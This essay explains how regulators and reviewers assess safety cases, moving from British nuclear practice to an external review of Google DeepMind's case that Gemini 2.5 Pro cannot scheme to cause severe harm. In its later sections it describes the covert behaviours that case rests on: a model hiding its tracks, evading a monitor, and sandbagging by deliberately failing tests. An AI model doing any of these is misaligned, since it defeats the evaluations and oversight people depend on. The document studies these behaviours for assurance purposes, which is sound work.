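# How regulators and evaluators judge safety cases for novel AI systems, and why weak cases get accepted

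## What a safety case is and what makes one weak

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case before a major decision, such as starting up a reactor or releasing a product, and an evaluator then judges whether the argument holds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Their use later spread to defence, rail, petrochemicals and, more recently, self-driving cars.

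Safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day, much later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for using them in AI companies and in regulation. It contrasts them with the older rule-based approach, in which a manufacturer shows that it followed the prescribed design or ran the prescribed tests. With a safety case, the manufacturer has to argue that the result is safe enough. Industries moved toward safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that following rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. According to Buhl and colleagues, practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and some critics think they give a false sense of assurance.

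### The parts of a case

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, use a guide called *Safety cases* (2026) that separates claims, arguments and evidence. In the guide, a claim is an assertion that the author must show to be true, such as that reactor fuel will stay intact and contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The evidence consists of facts such as engineering calculations, test results and operating records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The top claim is the statement that the whole case is meant to establish, and a key claim is a supporting claim whose failure would overturn the top claim. Buhl and colleagues add scope as a separate component, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running.

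Engineers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation in the 1990s. It turns plain text into a diagram of goals, strategies for meeting them and supporting evidence, with separate symbols for context and assumptions. Claims-Argument-Evidence is similar but uses fewer symbols, and it places the argument between a claim and its evidence so that readers can see when a reason is missing.

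Feakins and colleagues point to such a gap in a published framework for AI cyber risk, which links the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly to evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A diagram makes this gap easier to spot but does not prevent it. ONR prescribes neither notation, and its guide repeats an old warning that elaborate coloured charts can make both authors and readers overconfident.

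### The burden of proof

The developer must show that the system is safe. As Buhl and colleagues describe it, the system is assumed to be unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. British nuclear licensing works the same way. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* explains that most licence conditions set goals and let the "dutyholder", the company responsible for safety, decide how to meet them. An evaluator who finds a hole in the argument can therefore withhold approval without explaining how it would lead to harm.

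One practical reason for this arrangement is that developers have better access than regulators to the relevant information and expertise, so a regulator who had to prove danger would depend largely on the developer's own data.

In AI, the burden of proof can shift without anyone deciding to shift it. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the frontier AI literature treats a system as safe because its developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because test planes don't crash. The complaint is a little broad, since they grant that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the earlier stages. But the distinction matters because finding no danger supports a claim of safety only to the extent that the tests would have found the danger if it were there.

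### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot, and the top claim of its safety case is that the chatbot cannot materially help a novice make a pathogen. The case rests on three key claims.

- (a) The tests cover the relevant tasks.
- (b) The model fails them.
- (c) Failure in tests carries over to use.

This is an inability argument, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability needed to cause the harm. Claim (c) is the transfer step, the inference from how the model behaved in tests to how it will behave once people have it. Buhl and colleagues sketched a case with the same structure, in which a developer sets red lines for dangerous capabilities and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them.

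Developers already collect evidence of this kind. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon assessed whether the model counts as safe against a threshold for weapons proliferation. Amazon combined automated tests, including 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions and an 800-item test on 11 laboratory protocols, with uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can do by themselves.

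The chatbot case can be weak in four ways, and the remedy differs for each.

**The claim is too vague or too narrow.** "Materially", "novice" and "help" all need definitions before anyone can test the claim. Limiting the claim to novices may also make it too narrow. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A case about complete beginners could therefore be sound but leave out the people who matter most to the decision.

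Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team led by Stephen Barrett, found that the case did not define "severe harm". Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that, without such a consensus, the company had to state what scale of harm its case covered. They defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

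**The conclusion does not follow from the premises.** Every premise may be true and the conclusion still false. Suppose the tests cover all the relevant tasks and the model fails every one, both in testing and in use. A novice might still take a partly correct answer from the model, correct it with a textbook, and get further than with the textbook alone. The case therefore needs another claim, that a model that cannot complete the tasks cannot usefully help a person attempting them. More tests of the same kind will not establish that claim. Barrett's team reported missing steps of this kind in the Google DeepMind case too.

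**A premise is false.** Premise (a) is false if the harmful use involves weeks of back-and-forth with the model but the benchmark only asks single questions, because those questions don't cover the relevant tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier biology benchmarks asked the model a single question and scored the reply. The top claim can also be false for a given model. The same study reports that Anthropic ran longer trials with novices on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found notable uplift in acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

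In the Google DeepMind case, the doubtful premise was that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. From this the company inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human to do so. Barrett's team responded with two accidents in which nobody was being stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, so their objection depends on the CrowdStrike accident, which caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

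**The evidence is too thin.** A premise may be true even though the developer has given too little reason to believe it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically non-significant advantage over the internet alone. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. Both studies tested models that are now old. Neither establishes "no material help", because a trial can be too small to detect a real effect.

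Evidence for (c) is scarcer still. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes help with knowledge from "real uplift", which means raising an untrained person's practical skill until they can competently carry out a complex procedure. Its pilot gave one group ChatGPT o1 and the internet and another group only the internet, then had both attempt a common but complex laboratory procedure. Few public, systematic attempts of this kind preceded it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) partly explains the scarcity by noting that key evidence about malicious actors stays confidential and that testing is often prohibited because the dangers are so severe. Although these are good reasons for the evidence to be missing, an evaluator cannot count them as evidence.

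### A weak case is not an unsafe system

All four faults are in the safety case, and none of them shows whether the chatbot is dangerous. A model that is hopeless at biology might come with a weak case built on twenty quiz questions, but the model would still be safe. Likewise, nothing in the Barrett team's findings shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused severe harm.

An evaluator who confuses a weak safety case with an unsafe system can make mistakes in either direction. A developer may answer criticism of its case with "but the model is safe", which is what the case was supposed to establish. A critic may treat a sloppy case as proof of danger, when the right response could be two more months of testing. Sometimes the case is weak and the system is also unsafe, as with the RAF Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

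### Who judges, and what a verdict can do

A regulator's verdict on a safety case has the most force when the law lets the regulator withhold a licence. Buhl and colleagues report that in the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before a company may build or operate. They also describe a weaker arrangement for frontier AI, in which developers would have to submit safety cases but the regulator could not penalise developers or restrict a release. The regulator could still learn from the cases and write better rules later.

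Public institutes do technical work for governments. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches. Such an institute can test models, publish its findings and advise ministers or developers. It cannot block a system by refusing a licence, so it has to rely on persuasion.

Outside reviewers depend on what the developer chooses to show them, except where a law or contract requires an audit. Barrett's team of six worked about a day a week for three months. Their contact with Google DeepMind was limited to some clarification of the top claim at the start and a chance for the company to comment on the draft near the end. Publishing was the only way they could influence the company. They could not establish whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini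 2.5 or was only a research exercise.

A developer's internal committee can see unpublished results and can delay a release before anyone outside the company has heard of it. In the process Buhl and colleagues sketch, one team writes the case, a separate internal team evaluates it, and senior management decides. The committee's verdict is then advice to the people who want to launch the product, and they decide how much weight to give it.

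Any of these evaluators can make two errors. False acceptance is approving a system based on a weak case, and wrongful rejection is turning down a case that supports its top claim.

Wrongly accepting a safety case and wrongly rejecting one harm different people. If an evaluator accepts the weak chatbot case and the model turns out to be capable, the pathogen's victims will mostly be people who never used the product. If the model turns out to be harmless, nobody is hurt, but only by luck, and the evaluator may well accept the next case on the same terms. Wrongful rejection means delays, extra testing and lost sales for the developer, and it deprives users of the product's benefits, such as help with a biologist's routine laboratory work. The developer notices its losses at once and can complain, while the people exposed by a wrongful acceptance usually do not know that a decision was made.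 How much confidence an evaluator should demand depends on how the harm from wrongful acceptance compares with the harm from wrongful rejection.

Rejecting a weak case is not an error, even if the system is safe. The rejection has drawbacks, but the developer can usually remove them by repairing the case.

### What "novel" changes

A nuclear operator normally reviews its safety case at least every ten years, using its own inspection records and experience from similar plants around the world. A new chatbot has no operating history on the day it is released. Records from the previous model help only if the new one behaves like it, and that claim needs support too.

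Engineers can predict a pressure vessel's behaviour from its design to a fair degree, but no one can yet do this for a large language model. ONR expects anyone making a case for a novel system to justify, from research and development, the claim that they have the necessary understanding. For frontier AI, most of the evidence comes from watching the model's behaviour in tests, so the case depends heavily on whether those results transfer to deployment. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a coherent safety case is weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understand their system, because schedules are hurried and documents can be AI-generated.

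Uses also change, as people find new things to do with a general-purpose model and developers attach tools to it after release. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in their sketch with a margin that covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training. If the model improves beyond that margin, the developer must write a new case. Barrett's team saw a harder version of the problem. Some of the abilities that would invalidate an inability argument also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to add them.

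Finally, there are few agreed criteria for "safe enough". As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. They do not claim that their sketch would be adequate for a real system, and nobody has a method for testing whether a chatbot meets a limit that low.

British safety law uses a different kind of criterion, that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that a company must adopt a measure that reduces risk unless the sacrifice in money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test comes from the 1949 court judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. It deliberately favours safety, so a measure can be compulsory even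 if its costs exceed its benefits in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The larger the risk, the greater the disproportion a company must show before it may decline a measure. HSE says that spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be justified.

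Under ALARP, the chatbot's developer would have to do more than show that the model fails its tests. If a cheap filter on questions about growing pathogens would appreciably reduce the remaining risk, the developer should add it or explain why the burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction. Inspectors usually settle such questions by comparison with recognised good practice. Where a new technology has none, HSE tells its staff to follow existing practice as far as it goes and then weigh risk against sacrifice from first principles. That requires some estimate of the risk, which is the hard part for the chatbot. Meeting the ALARP standard also doesn't mean that no harm will follow. HSE calls this an uncomfortable thought, and accepts that the only way to eliminate the risk from an activity is to stop the activity.

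## How evaluators work through a safety case

Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) seldom read a whole safety case. They read the main claims and arguments broadly, examine a few parts closely, and judge the rest partly by what they find there. Reviewers of frontier AI also have more material than they can check, and few settled procedures for reviewing it, so the nuclear procedure is a good place to start.

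Inspectors judge cases against ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a 225-page document revised in January 2020. ONR uses the principles to keep judgements consistent across cases, and cautions that they are not sufficient as design or operating standards for a plant. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026), ONR consulted on a new edition in summer 2026 and expected to publish it in December.

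Eight of the principles concern safety cases themselves. ONR's guide for inspectors lists nine qualities a case should have, including completeness, verifiable evidence and balance. Balance requires the writers to point out weaknesses in the design and in their own case, and to explain what they have done about them. They should also disclose where they used AI to draft text, compile arguments or analyse safety.

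### Before reading the case

*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022), by one of ONR's principal inspectors, sets out the working procedure. The inspector first establishes why ONR is assessing the case, how far the assessment should go, and whether they have the expertise for it. Then, before reading much of the case, the inspector works out which topics a good case should cover, what the law requires, and what recognised good practice looks like.

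This order helps evaluators catch omissions, which Dallas thinks are often the most serious shortcomings. Someone who starts at page one tends to follow the author's train of thought and miss what the author forgot. In the chatbot example, an evaluator who had first listed the ways a novice might use the model, including conversations lasting weeks, would quickly notice that the tests covered only single questions.

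The inspector also checks whether the document is fit to assess. The company's committees should normally have scrutinised and approved it. ONR sometimes starts work before they finish, but its final assessment must be of the approved version. Dallas advises caution when a safety case contains a mass of evidence with very little argument, or a very long argument with little evidence.

The inspector can reject the case before detailed assessment if it is too thin or muddled to demonstrate safety, and Dallas tells inspectors not to be "unduly reticent" about doing so. The inspector must tell the company which shortfalls led to the rejection. The inspector should also remember that companies write safety cases for their own staff, so a document that a regulator finds awkward may still be useful to the people who run the plant.

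### Choosing what to sample

Inspectors take most of their samples from areas that matter greatly to safety, are new, or are highly uncertain, and a few from less important areas. Dallas recommends the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector examines a narrow part of the case in great detail. Suppose a case claims that a backup pump will always start within ten seconds. The inspector might follow that claim through several layers of references to the original test records, then visit the plant to check that the installed pump is the one in the records.

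An inspector can learn a lot about the rest of the case from a thin slice because the same organisation produced all of it with the same procedures. Dallas considers a weakness found this way "most unlikely to be an isolated case". The inspector then checks further samples only for that weakness, to learn how far it extends. When time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples and examine each one just as deeply. Three or four are enough for most inspections of a plant, and the inspector should normally choose them because a company could pick its best work.

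ONR advises inspectors to find out about a licensee's earlier safety cases before inspecting how it produces them, and to consider any persistent shortcomings when deciding how widely and deeply to look.

Sampling works well for finding faults that come from bad habits. It is less reliable for finding a single wrong number in a part of the case that nobody read, and Dallas gives no figures for how often inspectors miss one. Specialists can also miss a topic on the boundary of their fields when each assumes the other is covering it. Inspectors are supposed to agree at the outset who covers what.

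### Queries and spoken assurances

Companies often answer an inspector's queries in meetings, where an engineer may ask the inspector to take their word for something. Dallas allows an inspector to accept such an assurance without documents if at least one of the following holds:

- The case would stand without it.
- There is little or no room for misunderstanding.
- It is a matter of fact and does not depend on the speaker's opinion.
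- The speaker is competent, informed and authorised to give it, and is not repeating what someone else said.
- Earlier inspections have already established the point.

Taken alone, this list is lenient, because an inspector could accept an important assurance merely because it was simple. A separate rule largely prevents this by requiring the company to supply evidence for any matter central to the case, even if it has to repeat the work that led to the original assertion. When the inspector does accept an assurance, the written record must name the person who gave it, partly to remind that person that they are formally responsible.

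Companies also ask what would satisfy the inspector. Dallas wants inspectors to be constructive and explain what the law requires, but to leave the solution to the company. An inspector who designed the solution would later have to judge their own work.

### From a shortfall to a decision

An inspector who finds a serious gap discusses it early with the colleague responsible for the permission decision. Sometimes ONR requires the company to fix the problem before it grants permission. Other times it grants permission and logs a "regulatory issue", which commits the company to a plan of action. Issues range from Level 4, the least serious, to Level 1. The inspector also rates the case itself, and Dallas links each rating to a response.

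| Rating | What the inspector found | What ONR does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The case generally follows good practice, with minor deficiencies | Recommends permission and leaves the company to make improvements |
| Amber | A significant shortfall, or a systematic failure in the quality of the case | Considers withholding permission and logs an issue at Level 3 or above |
| Red | Major inadequacies that need prompt intervention | Withholds permission, raises the matter with the company's leadership and logs an issue at Level 1 or 2 |

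If the safety case for an operating plant gets a red rating, ONR's listed response includes directing the company to shut down the plant or process concerned.

ONR rates the case as the company formally submitted it. If ONR has to press the company to make major corrections, the company eventually gets its permission but keeps the lower rating, and ONR follows up the failure in the internal process that let the weak case through. However, an amber rating does not automatically block permission. The inspector has to decide whether a significant shortfall can wait, and the guide contains no formula for that decision.

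Dallas accepts that companies' deadlines may affect which case ONR takes up first, but says they must not affect how widely or deeply an inspector looks. The inspector also has to keep a full written record, because an accident may happen long after the assessment. A later inquiry or judicial review would consider whether a reasonable, suitably qualified person would have carried out the same assessment.

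### An assessor's own argument

Some assessors go beyond listing their expectations and build their own argument to compare with the company's. *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System* (Gao, Karpati and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Halden project, an international research programme on people, technology and organisations in the nuclear industry. The researchers developed the example in discussion with an expert assessor who knew the American regulations. The paper reports the assessor's personal opinions, not the position of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

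The example concerns the system that shuts down, or "trips", a reactor in an emergency. A company would try to show that this system is adequately safe. The assessor instead starts from the claim that nothing in the interaction between the system and its surroundings will degrade the trip. No company would put this claim at the top of its case, and it might not appear there as a separate claim. Part of it concerns whether the system's requirements are right, and part concerns whether the manufactured system meets them. Making it a single claim lets the assessor check whether the company has connected those two parts of its case.

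Gao and colleagues narrowed the claim to failures in the equipment that feeds signals to the protection system, and then divided the failures into three groups:

- single random failures, such as a stuck valve
- systematic failures that can hit several components at once, such as a fire or a design error
- everything else

The last group is included because the American design criteria are explicitly incomplete, and a company remains responsible for failures that the regulations don't list.

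For the first two groups, the company has to identify the possible failures, characterise them where it can, and deal with them. It can succeed at one task and fail at the next. At Fukushima, the operator knew about tsunamis and had a seawall, but underestimated how high the waves could be, and they reached 13 to 14 metres. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the safety analysis treated a small coolant leak as less severe than a large one, but the small leak turned out to have worse results. Nobody can anticipate the failures in the last group, so the company can only guard against them indirectly, with precautions such as conservative design, high-quality equipment and several layers of defence.

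Each claim at the bottom of the argument needs evidence both that the company chose a suitable method and that it applied the method properly. A company can justify an established method mostly by pointing to accepted practice, but it has to show that a new method is adequate and reliable. This is demanding for frontier AI, where developers often design tests specifically for the safety case that relies on them.

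Gao and colleagues also warn about confirmation bias and explain how to support a claim of completeness, such as "we have identified all the hazards". To support such a claim, the company should show that its method was likely to find every hazard, that the team was qualified, and that somebody made a proper effort to find more and found none. Confirmation bias is a risk because people writing a safety case usually start with the top claim and work down to the evidence, although the logic runs from the evidence up. They already know what they need the evidence to show by the time they reach it.

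The paper covers only parts of one argument. The assessor confirmed that the starting claim reflects how assessors think, but nobody tested whether assessors catch more faults when they build their own argument.

### Google DeepMind's argument and the review team

Barrett's team did similar work on a frontier AI model. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describes that work and is the source for this description of Google DeepMind's argument. The argument has two premises.

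- (a) To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
- (b) Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

A misaligned model is one that pursues objectives its developers did not intend. A model has situational awareness if it has information about itself and its deployment, can use that information, and seeks out more. If (a) is true, a model that lacks either stealth or situational awareness is safe in this respect. Google DeepMind supported (a) with published research and its own threat modelling, and (b) with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

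The six reviewers spent about four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, although some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and judging safety cases. It centres on defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step of the argument if they were true. The author has to answer every defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual doubt.

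After studying the method, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down their doubts before the group discussed it, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's view. The pooled notes contained many of the concerns that the team later developed, and the reviewers could already see that the case was incomplete. Those with more relevant experience spotted more problems. About six weeks of structured work followed.

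### Scope and system description

The reviewers first tried to work out what the case was for, and brainstormed fourteen possible purposes, from supporting a release decision to heading off regulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the public document describing the model, cites the case. That suggests the case played some part in the release decision. But a later version of the company's safety framework calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory, which suggests the case's purpose was research.

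They also found that the top claim was broader than the argument for it. The claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, but most of the text discusses severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended objectives. The claim also covers damage that a misaligned model might do without hiding anything. Barrett's team understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm however it arose. If so, the case depends on oversight at least as much as on the tests.

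The case did not clearly define "severe harm" or "internal deployment". Internal deployment could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The case did not specify which teams would use the model, for what work or under what supervision. It was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but it named no measurable change that would invalidate it sooner.

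Nor did the case describe the system beyond a language model with people overseeing it. Barrett's team drew up its own description, with eleven components in four layers:

- the people who set tasks and can intervene
- the software that assembles prompts, stores memory and runs the model as an agent
- the language model itself
- the access controls, monitors and tools

The reviewers judged that the company had mainly tested the language model on its own, but the system's other components can give the model information it lacks. A prompt may include where the model is running, and a memory store may let it accumulate details over many sessions. A model that seems unaware of its situation in a short test may therefore have much more information about it in deployment.

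The reviewers had to reconstruct this description because they had no access to Google DeepMind's internal documents. A criticism that depends on a memory store, for example, applies only if the deployed system has one.

### Risk analysis and criticality

The reviewers next worked out independently how an internally deployed model could contribute to severe harm, and compared their results with the company's threat model. They described two kinds of route. In one, a current model, or people's growing reliance on it, weakens safeguards that a later, more capable model will face. In the other, a model causes the harm directly.

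Some of the direct routes require neither stealth nor situational awareness. An employee might mistakenly give an AI agent far more access than its task needs, and an ordinary error by the agent could then spread widely. Barrett's team rated its examples of this kind as moderately plausible without extra safeguards, based on the reviewers' judgement rather than a measured frequency. These examples count against the broad top claim, but much less against the narrower claim about scheming, because they don't involve scheming.

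Criticality, or how much depends on the system or decision being right, determines how rigorous a case must be. Google DeepMind gave no assessment of it, so the reviewers made their own using three factors from car safety: how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed, and how well anyone could control the situation once it began. They rated severity high, exposure substantial and controllability uncertain, and concluded that the case needed the most stringent kind of assurance.

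The exposure rating is the least secure of these ratings because it depends on what "internal deployment" means. The reviewers argued that exposure would be substantial even if only Google DeepMind used the model, because the company influences later AI systems. This argument is weaker than one based on billions of Android users. The controllability rating doesn't require evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can scheme, since criticality is about what would happen if the safety case were wrong.

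### Checking the logic

The reviewers then went through the argument step by step, comparing it with published guidance on Claims-Argument-Evidence. They found undefined terms, steps with no stated justification, and evidence attached to claims with no explanation of why it supported them. They also objected to the "at least one" in premise (b). A model with stealth but no situational awareness might still cause harm if its prompt contained the information it needed, and one with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their supervision. If either ability can be enough for severe harm, Google DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

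Two reviewers looked for defeaters by each taking one branch of the argument, examining every claim in it, and then criticising the other's work. They attached each defeater to the claim it threatened and suggested a remedy where they could see one. One defeater was that the stealth tests might not reflect what the model could do with its tools and surrounding software. The reviewers suggested testing the whole system or narrowing the claim.

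Barrett's team marks ten of the twenty defeaters in the published list as ones Google DeepMind had already noted. These include the small number of people in the human comparison groups and the possibility that a model did badly on purpose. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a developer must do after admitting a doubt. Google DeepMind regarded the defeaters it had noted as important but expected the case to hold in the near future. Assurance 2.0 would still require the company to answer each one, or to assess the remaining risk and explain why it was acceptable, and the reviewers found no such assessment.

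Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, argues that searching for defeaters helps people understand a system, but warns that almost anything might count as one and that a long list can make the key issues harder to judge. He had ChatGPT and Gemini propose defeaters for the claims in a project report. Neither found the one he considered most important, although they did find its general type.

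He also used the overlap between the two lists to guess the total number of defeaters, as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The method gave a total of about 70 from a list of 40. Bloomfield doesn't treat the figure as meaningful, and notes that the two models may miss the same defeaters because their training data is similar. In that case, the true number would be higher. Counting defeaters is therefore a poor way to judge either a case or a review.

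### The premise about stealth

Premise (a) depends on the further claim that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company's diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" in support. The reviewers found neither in the paper, which had only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company or taking it over.

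Their counterexamples were the CrowdStrike outage and the Knight Capital trading loss. In each case, a single faulty change got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything. Google DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, while its paragraph was about sabotage. That reply would defend a narrower premise, that people cannot deliberately cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. But controls that miss an honest mistake may also miss a deliberate change that looks the same, so the narrower premise still needs evidence, which the company did not give.

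The case was a little stronger on situational awareness. Google DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that a model would need at least a basic level of it to cause severe harm. Barrett's team agreed that one of them supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but it does not establish how much. The other also discusses alignment failures that involve no situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that the literature supports treating situational awareness as relevant to safety and as a matter of degree, but does not identify a level below which a model is safe.

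### Rating the evidence

For each claim about the tests, two reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They considered using likelihood ratios but thought the numbers would be too subjective, so they used a verbal scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the real ability | Moderate | Weak |
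| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in use | Weak | Weak |

The bottom row is what the safety case needs, and it depends on transfer from the tests to real use.

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. The model did poorly on both, as a model without much stealth would be expected to. A third test, of long-term strategic rule-breaking, was less informative because a model could also fail it through bad planning. The other two measured skills such as persuasion as much as stealth.

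Barrett's team counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness. In nine of the eleven, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model might fail those nine because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, even if it understands its situation quite well.

These ratings should not be taken as measurements. The two reviewers who made them said the exercise was valuable because it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. The review is also slightly inconsistent, since one appendix treats the tests of persuasion and oversight as nearly neutral evidence on stealth, while another treats them as weak evidence against the company's claim.

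### The three counter-cases

A list of defeaters can leave a reader unsure which doubts matter most. A counter-case gathers related doubts into an argument with its own claim and evidence. Barrett's team brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising. In each, they argue that Google DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, without trying to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

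**The tests cannot show that the abilities are absent.** This counter-case has six arguments, and the reviewers considered any one of them sufficient if it was strong enough. One is that the situational awareness tests are narrow, and another is that testing has general limits when nobody can inspect a system's inner workings. A third is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A model aware enough to recognise a test might have a reason to fail it, so a poor score is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. Google DeepMind acknowledged this problem but, according to the reviewers, took no steps to rule it out.

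The reviewers complain in their summary that there is no "proof" that the model was not sandbagging. Taken literally, that standard would rule out almost any case based on behavioural tests. Elsewhere in the review they ask, more fairly, that developers disclose which measures they took to draw out a model's full ability.

**The case relies too much on human oversight.** The company compared overseeing an AI system to overseeing an employee but did not describe how the oversight would work in practice. The reviewers argued that the comparison is weak because AI systems can work faster and at a larger scale than people, and can produce more than anyone has time to check. People who oversee automated systems also get tired and come to trust them too much.

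**The case covers the product but does not cover the organisation.** Test results describe one version of a model on one occasion. The reviewers said a developer should also assure four things: control over changes to the model, the integrity of the testing software, the governance of safety decisions, and the competence and safety culture of the people involved. They held that a serious gap in any of these would undermine confidence in the deployment.

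The objection that the team saw only public documents applies most strongly to this last counter-case. Google may well have strict control over changes to its models, and there would be little reason to describe it in a research paper on stealth tests. The team's criticism is sound if a release decision was based entirely on the published case. If the case was one document among many, the team has shown only that it is insufficient alone. Readers also cannot check all of the reasoning, because the team's detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases were left out of the paper for length.

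### How much weight the review can bear

Barrett's team acknowledges that it judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If the case was a research exercise, many of its gaps are less serious, since nobody expects a hazard log in an exploratory paper. But the weak support for the inference from tests to use and the thin evidence for the oversight premise would be flaws in a research paper too.

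The review covers a single round, which the team describes as a first response. A full exchange might have settled some of the doubts quickly. For example, a sentence from Google DeepMind about who was using the model would have removed one of the main findings.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, to counteract the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. This approach can create its own bias, and the team describes no step in which someone argued the company's side. The reviewers also conclude that Assurance 2.0 worked well, but one of them, Bloomfield, helped create it. The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because they noticed many of the problems on their first reading, after studying the method, and no second team worked without it for comparison.

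The reviewers did credit Google DeepMind with making a clear claim, designing thoughtful tests and releasing those tests publicly. They found the case more explicit about its structure and possible defeaters than most public justifications for releasing frontier models, and they attributed its gaps to the state of the field. The number of faults found is a bad basis for comparing companies, because a developer that publishes a vague paragraph about safety gives reviewers far less to criticise. Barrett's team worried that its own criticism might discourage developers from publishing.

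### Rejecting a case early

The most basic gaps appeared very early, and Barrett's team suggests that a reviewer in close contact with the developer could have rejected the case at that point, asked for the missing risk analysis and system description, and waited for the answers before doing more work. Barrett's team instead spent part of its four person-months creating substitutes for documents that Google DeepMind may already have had. The team mentions METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as the closest related work and notes that its own contact with the developer was more limited.

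ONR's inspectors can reject a case at this stage, as Dallas describes, and a company that needs a licence has to respond. Early rejection saves the evaluator time and leaves the developer, who bears the burden of proof, to supply what is missing. It also stops the evaluator from repairing a weak case by guessing what the developer meant.

Reviewers have reasons not to stop too soon. The reviewers found that doing their own risk analysis helped them understand the system, and that doing it before they saw the developer's version protected them from its assumptions. A developer asked for missing documents might also supply them without improving the argument. And some faults appear only on close inspection. A reviewer who returned the case because it lacked a system description might not yet have noticed that nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, and the developer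 could have come back with an excellent description and the same tests.

An evaluator can reduce that risk by tracing one claim all the way down to its evidence before sending the case back. If the evaluator had followed the situational awareness claim down to the individual tests, Google DeepMind would have learned of a fault in its evidence at the same time as it received the request for missing documents.

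## When the evidence is sufficient

An evaluator who has traced a claim down to its tests still has to decide whether the tests are enough. They are enough when they support the developer's specific claim with the confidence needed to approve it, which depends on what the approval would allow.

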